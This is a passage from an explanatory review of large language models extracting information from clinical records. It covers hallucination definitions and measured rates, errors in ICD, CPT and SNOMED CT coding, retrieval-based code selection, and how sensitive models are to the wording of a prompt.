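Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, use the word more broadly. They had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and doctors marked every sentence in the notes that the transcript did not support. They found 191 hallucinated sentences and sorted them into four types:

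| Type | Meaning | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Information with no basis in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | The note contradicts a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | The note mixes topics that are unrelated in the transcript | 33 |
| Causality | The note gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 |

Under the stricter definition, most of the 56 negation errors would probably count as inaccuracies rather than hallucinations, which would lower the hallucination rate by more than a quarter for the same output.

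*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, discussed below, uses yet another definition, which includes any output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, if the error could alter a clinical decision. Under that definition, the guess about osteoporosis might not count as a hallucination if the patient turned out to have the disease. For extraction it should count, because the database is supposed to hold what the doctors recorded.

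It is useful to distinguish inaccuracies from hallucinations because they don't necessarily improve together. The share of emergency summaries with an inaccuracy, where the model misreported something in the note, fell from 36% with GPT-3.5 to 10% with GPT-4. The share with a hallucination, where the model added something that wasn't in the note, fell only from 64% to 42%.

Misreadings may also be more dangerous than hallucinations. An emergency physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Misreadings averaged 0.70 and hallucinations 0.42, although the highest-rated error was the invented stroke, at 6. Only one physician rated the errors, and only ten of them were misreadings.

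### Why models guess

A language model learns to predict which word is likely to come next in a huge amount of text, and this training doesn't involve comparing its output with a particular patient's record. After a sentence about an 82-year-old with a broken hip, "osteoporosis" is a likely word whether or not a doctor has diagnosed it. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) attributes hallucination to this kind of training, which it argues makes models overconfident. Its experiments compare models that are already trained and different prompts, so they don't test that explanation directly.

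The way models are scored can add to the problem. On a test where every question has an answer and a blank earns zero, the same as a mistake, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If developers use such tests to choose and tune models, they will favour models that guess.

F1 has a similar bias. Suppose a model returns R items, of which t are right, and the reference standard contains T items. Its F1 is 2t/(R + T). If it adds one more item with probability p of being right, its expected F1 becomes 2(t + p)/(R + T + 1). This is an increase whenever p is greater than t/(R + T), which is half the current F1. In the earlier worked example, where F1 was 0.67, a ninth item would raise the expected score if it had more than a one in three chance of being right. A team that picks its model or prompt by F1 may therefore choose one that adds items more likely to be false than true.

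In extraction, unlike in an exam, "not stated" can be the right answer. Jain and colleagues accepted "not reported" as one of four labels for each receptor, so a model lost credit if it invented a result for a report that had none. But plain accuracy counts an invented result and a missed one as equal errors. A researcher who considers inventions worse can penalize them more. If a right value earns one point, "not stated" earns zero and a wrong value loses three, giving a value raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

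It's hard to say how much of any particular error comes from training and how much from scoring. Miao and colleagues decline to explain GPT-4's results because OpenAI has published little about how it built the model. Their data show that GPT-4 doesn't always guess. When they asked it why patients had switched contraceptives, its answers for 1,136 of the 1,964 notes contained no relevant reason.

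Asking a model to reason before it answers also seems to help. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* tested 11 models on medical reasoning and on retrieving biomedical information, and such prompts significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. One such prompt raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.6% to over 97%, so at least some of the model's errors could be avoided without further training.

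### Measured rates in extraction

Miao and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements of hallucination in extraction. They gave GPT-4 one note at a time and asked which contraceptive the patient had stopped, which one she had started and why she had switched. A clinical reviewer checked the reasons GPT-4 gave for 93 notes and found them accurate for 91.4% and free of hallucination for 97.8%.

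GPT-4 gave eight inaccurate answers, but only two of its answers contained something the reviewer could not derive from the note. At least six of the inaccurate answers therefore contained no unsupported information, and a study that reported only the hallucination rate would have missed them.

The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only two hallucinations in 93 notes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 7.6%. The 93 notes may also include some for which GPT-4 returned no reason and so could not have invented one. If GPT-4 gave no relevant reason for the same share of these notes as it did overall, it stated a reason for only about 39 of them, and the hallucination rate among those would be 5%.

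The researchers tried six prompts, which differed in the role they gave the model and in the output format. F1 for identifying the type of contraceptive ranged from 0.817 to 0.849 for the one started and from 0.827 to 0.881 for the one stopped, and the differences between prompts were not significant. But the reviewer checked for hallucinated reasons under only one prompt, the one that had done best on contraceptives stopped, so the study doesn't show whether the other five would have produced more of them.

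The remaining notes had no human labels, so the researchers compared GPT-4's answers with the hospital's prescription data. By that measure, GPT-4 did far worse at identifying the contraceptive stopped, with an F1 of 0.439. But the prescription data often disagreed with the notes. On the 93 notes that a person had labelled, Cohen's kappa between the human labels and the prescription data was only 0.217 for contraceptives stopped. Many of GPT-4's apparent errors may therefore have been correct readings of the note.

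Jain and colleagues did not measure hallucination, but they suggest that precision and recall give some indication of it. The fields included the oestrogen receptor and HER2, two proteins that help determine which drugs will work against a breast tumour. With instructions alone, GPT-4o mini had a precision of less than 60% for HER2, which they take as a sign of a higher risk of false values. GPT-5 nano had a recall of 62% for the oestrogen receptor, and they suggest that it was more likely to miss values than to fabricate them.

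This reasoning works for a list of items but less well for a field with four possible answers. If a pathology report doesn't mention HER2 and the model writes "negative", the error lowers both precision for "negative" and recall for "not reported", so invented answers can also cause low recall.

Averages over the four answers can mislead too. When the prompt asked GPT-4o mini to extract evidence step by step first, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on HER2 was 93.8% to 97.3%, yet its F1 was 56.6%. A few mistakes on a rare answer can cause a gap this wide because they greatly lower the average F1. To find the hallucination rate, the researchers would need to measure how often the model supplied a HER2 result when the report lacked one.

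An error in one field can also make a conclusion drawn from several fields wrong. A breast cancer is triple-negative if it tests negative for all three proteins, so wrongly extracting one result as positive is enough to miss a case. In the best run, GPT-4o mini found 45 of 53 triple-negative cancers and wrongly labelled 2 of the 479 others as triple-negative. Jain and colleagues conclude that a pathologist must still review the results.

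### Measured rates in summaries

Hallucination rates vary much more for free-text summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count as a hallucination.

| Study | What the model wrote | What the researchers counted | Share with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
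| Miao and colleagues | Reasons for switching contraceptives | Notes | 2 of 93 (2.2%) |
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from mock consultations | Sentences | 191 of 12,999 (1.47%) |
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency department summaries | Whole summaries | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Bodanki and colleagues | Summaries of inpatient records | Single facts | 11.79% of 40,452 |

The first three rows all describe June 2023 versions of GPT-4 run at a temperature of 0, so newer models can't explain the difference between 1.47% and 42%. The studies by Miao and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues also used the same hospital database.

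Much of the difference between the two studies' hallucination rates comes from the unit they counted. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences among 12,999, which came from 450 notes, an average of 29 per note. If each hallucinated sentence had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one, the same share that Williams and colleagues found. The real share must be lower, because 54 of the 191 sentences came from a single experiment with 25 notes, but it could be as high as 36%. A doctor who has to sign the notes would care more about the rate per note than the rate per sentence, which a vendor could truthfully advertise.

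If each statement has a 2.2% chance of containing a hallucination and the errors are independent, a summary with 25 statements has a 43% chance (1 − 0.978²⁵) of containing at least one. GPT-4's emergency summaries had a median of 235 words, enough for about 25 statements. Each patient's entry in a database with 25 fields would carry the same risk. The rate for contraceptives was low partly because the researchers asked for so little information.

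Williams and colleagues list 48 hallucinations in GPT-4's emergency summaries. Of these, 27 concerned what should happen after the visit, such as appointments, medication plans and advice on when to return. In another 15, GPT-4 filled in redacted text. Only six were invented symptoms, diagnoses, causes or emergency department treatments.

A discharge summary normally ends with a plan, and GPT-4 tended to write one even when the doctor's note had none, despite an explicit instruction not to include information absent from the note. When the researchers set aside errors involving redactions, follow-up instructions and advice on returning, the share of summaries with no error of any kind, including omissions, rose from 33% to 47%. An extraction form with no follow-up field would avoid most of the invented plans, and notes in everyday hospital use have no redacted passages for a model to fill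 in.

Other features of the studies raise or lower the rates. Williams and colleagues excluded notes of 3,500 tokens or more, so that each would fit in GPT-3.5's context window, and summarised only one note per visit. Their figures therefore don't include errors caused by cutting a long record to fit. Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus AI, used short mock consultations in a series of attempts to improve a product the company makes.

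In one group of those attempts, the prompts had GPT-4 fill a JSON schema and write "[NOT MENTIONED]" in any field that the consultation did not cover. The first version produced four hallucinations in 25 notes and the last produced three. This is some evidence that a strict schema need not cause many hallucinations if it includes a way to mark missing information.

In another experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from each transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Hallucinations rose from 9 to 54 and omissions from 138 to 235, compared with an earlier prompt that produced the note directly. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that extracting evidence first improved accuracy. The results may differ because their models still had the pathology report when they gave the final answer, whereas GPT-4 had to write the note from isolated facts without the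 conversation.

The preprint on Epic IP Insights gives the most recent figure in the table, 11.79%, and the only one from a tool inside a hospital's EHR software. The figure is the share of individual facts that were flagged. The 671 summaries averaged about 60 facts each, so a typical summary had around seven flagged facts. An automatic detector flagged them, rather than doctors. According to Yesil Science, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the facts in a validation set, but that set had only five summaries and 295 facts. If all the disagreements were false alarms and the detector made them equally often across the 671 summaries, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong and the corrected rate would be nearly 9%.

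The tool was also inconsistent. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning. Clinicians seem to have noticed its limits. Although 97.8% of those surveyed found it easy to use, only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification.

These rates mean little unless we know how often people make the same errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians at UCSF reviewed narratives for 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. The model's narratives had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the doctors' narratives were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors, according to the research team, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Asgari and colleagues also found slightly more hallucinations in clinicians' notes than in GPT-4's.

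This comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. A doctor may know something about the patient that nobody wrote down, as the UCSF authors point out, and reviewers who have only the notes will mark it as unsupported. A model has no such knowledge, so any detail it adds is a guess. Lenient reviewing is also not the only reason doctors match or outperform models. At NYU Langone Health in New York, where residents worked with AI drafts for 100 admissions, supervising physicians flagged more inaccuracies in those drafts than in summaries by doctors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

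### Causes and dates

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* also reports that physicians attributed 64–72% of the hallucinations remaining in its tests to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, not to missing medical knowledge. Those tests involved medical reasoning and retrieving biomedical information, so the finding may not apply to extraction. Copying a tumour's size from a report, for example, requires little reasoning. If the same pattern does hold for extraction, hospitals should concentrate their checks on dates, sequences and stated causes.

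The available counts suggest that errors of cause and time make up a much smaller share of hallucinations in text based on a patient's own record or consultation. In Asgari and colleagues' study, only 20 of the 191 hallucinations involved an unstated cause. The study had no category for errors of time, but even if all 33 contextual errors had been about time, the two groups together would make up 28%. GPT-4 invented a cause in only one of the 48 hallucinations in its emergency summaries, when it attributed a headache to changes after surgery.

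In six of the ten inaccuracies in those summaries, GPT-4 confused what someone had planned, arranged or done. Two presented an interim plan as the final one. Three got follow-up details wrong, for example by advising a patient to arrange appointments that already existed. Another concerned a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received. A database with a single field for "treatment" would make the same mistake more likely.

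Causes may be easier to extract when the doctor has written them down. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 why patients had switched contraceptives, and it invented part of the answer in only two of 93 notes. The order of events was also fairly simple, because each note came from the visit at which the switch took place. It would be much harder to use dozens of notes that partly contradict one another to work out which contraceptive a patient was using three years earlier.

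## Invented and wrong medical codes

Hospitals record many diagnoses as codes because codes are easier than words to count and use for billing. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the main system for diagnoses. American hospitals use a more detailed edition, ICD-10-CM, which replaced ICD-9-CM in 2015. They bill for procedures with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes. SNOMED CT is a larger vocabulary for clinical details such as symptoms, findings and test results.

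The note usually doesn't include the code. For the woman with the subdural bleed, the ICD-10-CM code is I62.00, and a model has to produce that code from its training or look it up. If it writes I63.00 instead, the database will show a stroke caused by a clot in an artery, which doctors often treat with drugs that make bleeding worse. The model could also write I62.08, and the database would then hold a code that doesn't exist.

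The first three characters of an ICD code give the general category, and later ones add detail. SNOMED CT identifiers are much harder to guess. *Towards automated phenotype definition extraction using large language models* (Tekumalla and Banda, 2024) lists classes I to IV of angina as 61490001, 41334000, 85284003 and 89323001, so a model that has learned three of them still can't work out the fourth. Training data also contains few codes. *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* (Lee and Lindsey, 2024) notes that clinical papers and abstracts, a common source of medical training text, typically leave codes out.

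### Recalling a code from its description

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, tested models' memory for codes separately from their ability to read notes. They collected the more than 27,000 codes that Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York had used over twelve months, then gave each model the standard description of a code and asked for the code.

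| Exact matches | ICD-9-CM (7,697 codes) | ICD-10-CM (15,950 codes) | CPT (3,673 codes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

These results date from December 2023. The researchers attribute the errors partly to models processing text in tokens, which split a code without regard to its structure. For some descriptions, no rewording of the prompt produced the right code. GPT-3.5 also gave the same wrong ICD-10-CM codes an average of 93.6 times, compared with 3.7 for GPT-4. The CPT code that nearly every model repeated most was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, and the researchers found no pattern that explained it.

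To give credit for near misses, two physicians reviewed 200 codes from each coding system. Where GPT-4 or another model had given a different code, they scored how close its meaning was to the original. An average score of 4 or more out of 5 counted as equivalent, and a score between 3 and 4 counted as correct but too general. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) gives an example of each. For "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction", GPT-4 gave the code for "nodular prostate", which is equivalent. For "unspecified adverse effect of anesthesia", GPT-3.5 gave a code for other adverse effects "not elsewhere classified", which is too general.

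In this sample, 10.9% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes were equivalent to the correct code and 13.0% were too general. Together, these two groups contain only about eleven codes, and the physicians agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.46 to 0.60, depending on the system).

The researchers counted a code as fabricated if it was missing from the UMLS Metathesaurus, a large American collection of medical vocabularies, which let them check the full set automatically. Among GPT-4's wrong answers, 18.5% of the ICD-10-CM codes were fabricated, compared with 6.1% of the CPT codes and 2.9% of the ICD-9-CM codes. ICD-10-CM codes can be longer than the others, which probably leaves more ways to produce a plausible code that doesn't exist. But most of GPT-4's wrong codes were real codes for something else. Errors were most likely after the first three characters, so the model often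 identified the right family of diseases but got the detail wrong.

### Why another study found 99%

*AI integration in nephrology* (Abdelgadir, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2024) reported far better results from tests in April 2024. Two kidney specialists wrote 100 imaginary cases and agreed on the most suitable ICD-10 code for each. ChatGPT 4.0 gave that code in 99 cases in each of two rounds two weeks apart. ChatGPT 3.5 gave it in 91 cases in the first round and 87 in the second.

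Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of codes. Soroush and colleagues counted every code once, however rarely doctors used it, and half of their ICD-10-CM codes were used nine times or fewer in the year. The kidney specialists wrote about common conditions. A fairer comparison is with the 200 ICD-10-CM codes that Soroush and colleagues sampled in proportion to use. These codes had a median of about 1,700 uses, and GPT-4 matched 75.5% of them exactly. Frequency of use could therefore explain nearly two-thirds of the gap between 34% and 99%. The only condition ChatGPT 4.0 missed, both times, was Bartter syndrome, a rare inherited kidney disorder.

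The design of the cases may explain much of the rest. Someone who writes a case with one code in mind is likely to include the details that point to it. Some ICD-10-CM descriptions, by contrast, differ only in which leg is broken or whether the visit is the first for the injury. Abdelgadir and colleagues add that they asked for the most suitable code, which allowed more flexibility than exact matching, and that they may have used a better version of GPT-4.

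*Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* (2025) similarly found that open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were right more than 85% of the time on ICD-10 codes in German urologists' notes, which also involve a narrow range of diseases. A clinic that codes routine referrals might see accuracy near the higher figures, but a researcher looking for rare diseases should expect much lower accuracy from a model recalling codes from memory.

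### Telling real codes from fake ones

In January 2024, Lee and Lindsey tested whether models could recognise fake ICD codes and leave them out. They mixed real codes with fakes, made by small changes such as altering the last digit, and asked eight models to name only the real ones. GPT-4 ignored 36% of the fakes, and the other models ignored none. The test seems to have been very small, because most of the scores are multiples of one-eleventh.

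The models could also give convincing but wrong meanings for real codes. For example, C40.22 means cancer of the long bones of the left leg, but GPT-4 described it as cancer of the short bones of the left leg, and GPT-3.5 as liver cancer.

Invented codes can distort a whole study, because researchers often find patients with a disease by searching a database for a list of codes, called a phenotype definition. Tekumalla and Banda asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write such lists and compared them with ten that experts had made. On average, 38% of GPT-3.5's codes and 32% of GPT-4's were hallucinated, rising to 83% and 69% for the worst condition. A code that doesn't exist matches no patients, so the search still runs but misses people.

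Those averages may be too high. The paper's example of a hallucination is Z91.010, which GPT-4 labelled "History of peanut allergy". Z91.010 is a real ICD-10-CM code for peanut allergy, but the model called it ICD-10, and the international edition doesn't include it. The researchers also checked the codes with a customised version of ChatGPT linked to code dictionaries, which can make mistakes too.

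Newer models still invent codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that 18.7% to 36.9% of the SNOMED CT identifiers GPT-5.2 produced without a search tool were invalid, depending on the task setup. Most of the invalid identifiers had the wrong last digit, which is a check digit calculated from all the others. A made-up number has only about a one in ten chance of ending in the correct digit.

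The phrases most likely to produce an invented identifier included WBC (white blood cells) and MCV (the average size of red blood cells). These errors probably occur because training text seldom shows the SNOMED CT identifiers beside the terms. The terms themselves are common in notes, since both are routine blood test results.

### What a lookup catches

Software can catch an invented code by searching for it in the official list. But the list doesn't show whether a real code fits the patient. Here are four wrong answers for the woman with the subdural bleed:

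| Model's answer | Meaning in ICD-10-CM | Does a lookup reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| I62.08 | None | Yes |
| I62.0 | Heading for subdural bleeds without an injury | Only if the list is limited to billable codes |
| I63.00 | Stroke due to a clot in an artery | No |
| I48.91 | Atrial fibrillation | No |

Checking codes against a list of valid ones would, on its own, have done little to improve the accuracy that Soroush and colleagues measured. Deleting every nonexistent ICD-10-CM code from GPT-4's answers would have raised the share of correct codes only from 34% to about 39%. Restricting the list to billable codes would have helped a little more, but 68.8% of the wrong codes were both real and billable.

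*Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) combines a lookup with exclusion rules, such as one against giving a man a pregnancy code. These rules catch some misapplied codes but are unlikely to catch I48.91, because atrial fibrillation is an ordinary diagnosis for a woman of 71.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

A better fix is to have the model look up codes instead of generating them from memory. The model extracts a phrase such as "subdural bleed", a search engine finds the official descriptions closest to it, and the model chooses among them. With this kind of retrieval, GPT-5.2's share of invalid SNOMED CT identifiers fell to zero.

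The search engine may contribute more than the language model. In *Large language models as medical code selectors* (2026), de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues tested 33 models on the International Classification of Primary Care, which has about 1,300 categories. They used 437 phrases in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a code search engine. Each model received a phrase with at least ten candidate codes and could leave the answer blank if none fitted.

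GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.43 without the candidates. Adding them raised its score by 0.27 to 0.31, which still left it below 0.75. Taking the first search result, with no language model, scored 0.80. Of the 33 models, 28 scored higher than that, and the best, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87.

Invalid codes nearly disappeared for most models. The researchers suspect this was because the models chose from candidate codes found by a search, but they didn't test this separately. The models rarely left an answer blank, however, and sometimes chose a code for an unintelligible phrase. In 49% of the false positives, a correct code was among the candidates but the model chose another. In 35%, the phrase was too vague for any code, and in the remaining 16%, a correct code existed but the search had not found it. The model should have left the answer blank in these last two groups, which make up just over half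 of the errors. Looking up the chosen codes would have caught almost none of the errors, because nearly all the codes were real.

Sometimes several codes are plausible for a phrase, and only the rest of the note can show which is correct. The primary care system has four codes for chest pain, depending on whether it comes from the heart (K01), the muscles and bones (L04) or the lungs (R01), or has no stated source (A11). The benchmark didn't test this kind of choice, because it gave the models phrases without notes and could accept more than one code as correct.

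*Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* (2025) describes how Mount Sinai researchers tested the approach on notes from 500 emergency visits. Nine models first described the diagnosis in words. A search of more than a million hospital records then returned ten similar descriptions and how often each had occurred, and the models used these to choose a code. Emergency physicians and two AI systems judged the codes without knowing where they came from. The models did better with the search than without it, and in many cases better than the doctors who had coded the visits.

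Doctors' codes are not a very high standard, though. De Almeida and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 23 clinicians coded simulated cases and only about half of their codes were appropriate. The Mount Sinai result also covers only the main diagnosis of patients who went home from the emergency department.

*Understanding Tradeoffs in Clinical Text Extraction* used search to replace a model's wording with standard terms, which made the output more consistent but could not restore a diagnosis that the model had failed to extract.

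### Coding whole notes

Patients who stay in hospital usually need many codes. The discharge summaries that *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) uses to test ICD-10-CM coding average 12.85 codes each. Errors add up, as they do across the statements in a summary. If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate per code would get all 13 codes right for 88% of patients, and one that is 90% accurate would do so for only 25%. The model also has to decide which conditions count as background history and need no code, which a test with one code per case doesn't require.

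A model may identify a disease and still give the wrong code for it. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (2025), Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues gave five models sections of 300 discharge summaries, leaving out the diagnosis. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, named the main diagnosis correctly in 90% of cases but gave the right ICD-9 code in only 45.3%. The figures were 85% and 42.6% for Llama 3.1, and 79% and 14.6% for Gemini 1.5.

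The scoring probably exaggerates this gap. A diagnosis counted as correct if a program scored its wording as similar enough to the doctor's, which is more lenient than comparing codes. The researchers also converted newer codes in the records to ICD-9, and such conversions are not always exact.

Training a model on the code list solves only part of the problem. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (2025), fine-tuning on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, after further training on variations in wording, the exact match rate was 69.2%, though 87.2% of the codes were in the right category. Real notes are harder to code because the model must first work out which description applies.

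Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, tested procedure coding on reports of 100 operations for meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. They gave GPT-4o the full German procedure catalogue and a list of the codes their department often used. GPT-4o's basic coding was correct for 78% of the operations, compared with 99% for the surgeons and 100% for professional coders. A version of GPT customised for medical coding reached 89%. It was also better than the surgeons at including every code that could increase the hospital's payment (83% against 69%), partly because surgeons often gave the wrong code, or none, for nerve monitoring during the operation.

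The models invented codes even when they had the catalogue. Lehmann and colleagues report hallucinations in 15% of cases for GPT-4o and 7% for the customised version, including a made-up code for stopping bleeding with an electric current. The models' most common error was adding a real code for cranioplasty, a repair of the skull. The surgical reports describe in detail how the surgeon put the piece of bone back at the end of the operation, and the models apparently coded this as a separate procedure. Checking the codes against the catalogue would catch the made-up code but not the cranioplasty code, which someone who knows the coding rules would have to find by reading the report.

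## How the wording of an instruction changes the answer

Suppose two doctors ask a model about the woman with the subdural bleed. One writes "List the patient's medications" and the other writes "Which drugs does this patient take?" The first answer could reasonably include warfarin, which the hospital stopped, and vitamin K, which it gave as an antidote. The second should contain only amlodipine. The two prompts seem interchangeable but differ in meaning, so different answers to them are not an error. It would be an error if "What drugs does this patient take?" produced a different list from "Which drugs does this patient take?", because those questions mean the same thing.

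Only that last case is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. Studies of prompts often group it with two other kinds of change. One adds information, such as "leave out any drug that the hospital has stopped", so the model doesn't have to guess whether to include those drugs. The other changes the method, for example by asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. People make both changes to get different output, so a different answer is not a sign of instability.

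*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) separately measures the effects of adding medical definitions to a prompt, adding one worked example, and paraphrasing the question. Most of the research separates these changes less clearly.

### Twelve people write the same instructions

Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues hired 20 medical professionals, including physicians, nurses and medical writers, from countries such as the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan. For each task, they read a description with a fictitious note and wrote an instruction. The only rule was that the instruction had to make the model return a valid label or a list. The researchers dropped anyone who wrote poor instructions or did not finish, which left 12 people. The results therefore exclude the worst instructions that real users might write.

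The researchers then ran all the instructions on seven open models from 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Ten of the 16 tasks were yes/no questions, and the other six involved extracting lists of drugs, problems, tests and similar items. For the same task and model, the best and worst instructions differed by up to 0.6 in AUROC and 0.4 in F1. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, a drop of 0.6 means that the model scored at most 0.4 with the worst instruction, so it ranked patients less accurately than chance, which would score 0.5.

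The table gives the mean score over the 12 instructions for some of the tasks and models, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. Clinical Camel is a medical version of Llama 2 13B, and Asclepius of Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | Clinical Camel 13B | Llama 2 7B | Asclepius 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma (AUROC) | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.15 | 0.73 ± 0.09 |
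| Alcohol abuse (AUROC) | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.14 | 0.52 ± 0.18 | 0.84 ± 0.15 | 0.89 ± 0.08 |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| Medications (F1) | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.56 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| Treatments (F1) | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |

Mistral hardly varied on asthma but varied a lot on medications, so a model that is steady on one task may not be on another.

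Of the three clinical models, Clinical Camel best fits Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' description of clinical models as especially brittle. Its standard deviation averaged 0.094 over the six extraction tasks, compared with 0.054 for Llama 2 13B. But Asclepius averaged 0.027, compared with 0.058 for Llama 2 7B, and MedAlpaca was about level with its general counterpart, Alpaca. On the yes/no tasks, only MedAlpaca was clearly less steady than its counterpart, and Alpaca scored so close to chance on most of those tasks that its scores had little room to vary. There is stronger evidence that medical training failed to raise average scores, since the clinical models generally scored lower than the general models other than Alpaca.

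Some of the variation probably comes from differences in the instructions' content. When the researchers ranked the instructions, a few people's were near the top for most models, and one person's were consistently near the bottom. The rankings would not agree like this if each model responded to wording in its own arbitrary way, so some people probably explained the task better. Experience with language models did not account for the difference, and some novices regularly wrote better instructions than experienced users.

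The scoring may also exaggerate how much wording matters in extraction. An instruction loses credit under exact match if it leads a model to write "aspirin 81 mg" where the reference standard has "aspirin", though a reader would accept either. The people who wrote the instructions also never saw the output, whereas a doctor can rephrase a question, at least when the answer is obviously useless.

### Differences between groups of patients

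Changing the wording could also make a model less accurate for some patients than for others. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this on predicting death in hospital, using 160 patients from MIMIC-III. Llama 2 7B and Asclepius both tended to do worse for non-White patients. Depending on the instruction, the gap in AUROC between White and non-White patients reached 0.21 for Llama 2 7B and 0.35 for Asclepius. The gap between men and women reached 0.16 for Llama 2 7B and 0.19 for Asclepius. Llama 2 7B did worse for women with all 12 instructions.

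These large gaps come from small groups. Only 49 of the patients were non-White. If one in eight of them died, that would be about six deaths, and moving one of those six from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom would change the group's AUROC by about 0.17. Each figure is also the largest of 12, which makes it more likely to reflect chance. The consistent result for women is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because all 12 instructions were tested on the same 76 women.

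The researchers suggest that staff may write differently about patients of different races, which could explain the gap if it is real. They also note that "non-White" combines very different groups. The results are a good reason to check accuracy by group whenever a prompt changes, but they are too imprecise to show how large the effect usually is.

### Measuring the variation

The difference between the best and worst score is easy to understand, but it says nothing about the scores in between. Here are invented F1 scores for two models, each given the same five instructions:

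| | Scores | Average | Best minus worst | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90, 0.86, 0.84, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Model B | 0.77, 0.76, 0.75, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Model A has the higher average, and four of its five scores are higher than any of model B's. A research team that can test the instructions on labelled notes should choose model A and use the first instruction. If doctors will type their own questions and nobody will check the answers against labels, model B may be safer, because one of the five instructions lowers model A's score to 0.50. A study that tested only one instruction would not show that the choice of model depends on how it will be used.

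The gap between best and worst also tends to grow with the number of instructions tested. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard deviations for five instructions and 3.3 for twelve, so the gaps from two studies are comparable only if both tested the same number. The 0.6 gap reported by Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues is the largest among 70 combinations of model and yes/no task. The typical gap is smaller but still a serious problem for these models. By the same arithmetic, the average standard deviation of about 0.085 across those combinations suggests a typical gap of nearly 0.3. For extraction, the average of 0.058 suggests a typical gap of about 0.2 in F1.

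Comparing overall scores can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model reads one note from each of 100 patients twice, with a differently worded instruction each time, and gets 80 right in each run. The scores are the same, but if the 20 errors fall on different notes in each run, the two runs disagree about 40 patients. Researchers can detect this by counting how often a rewording changes the answer for the same patient.

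Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, go further and measure changes in the probability of each answer. Their index takes a set of N prompts with the same intent, x₁ to x_N, and the model's answer to each, y₁ to y_N. For every pair of prompts, it compares how probable an answer is under the prompt that produced it and under the other prompt:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log(P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

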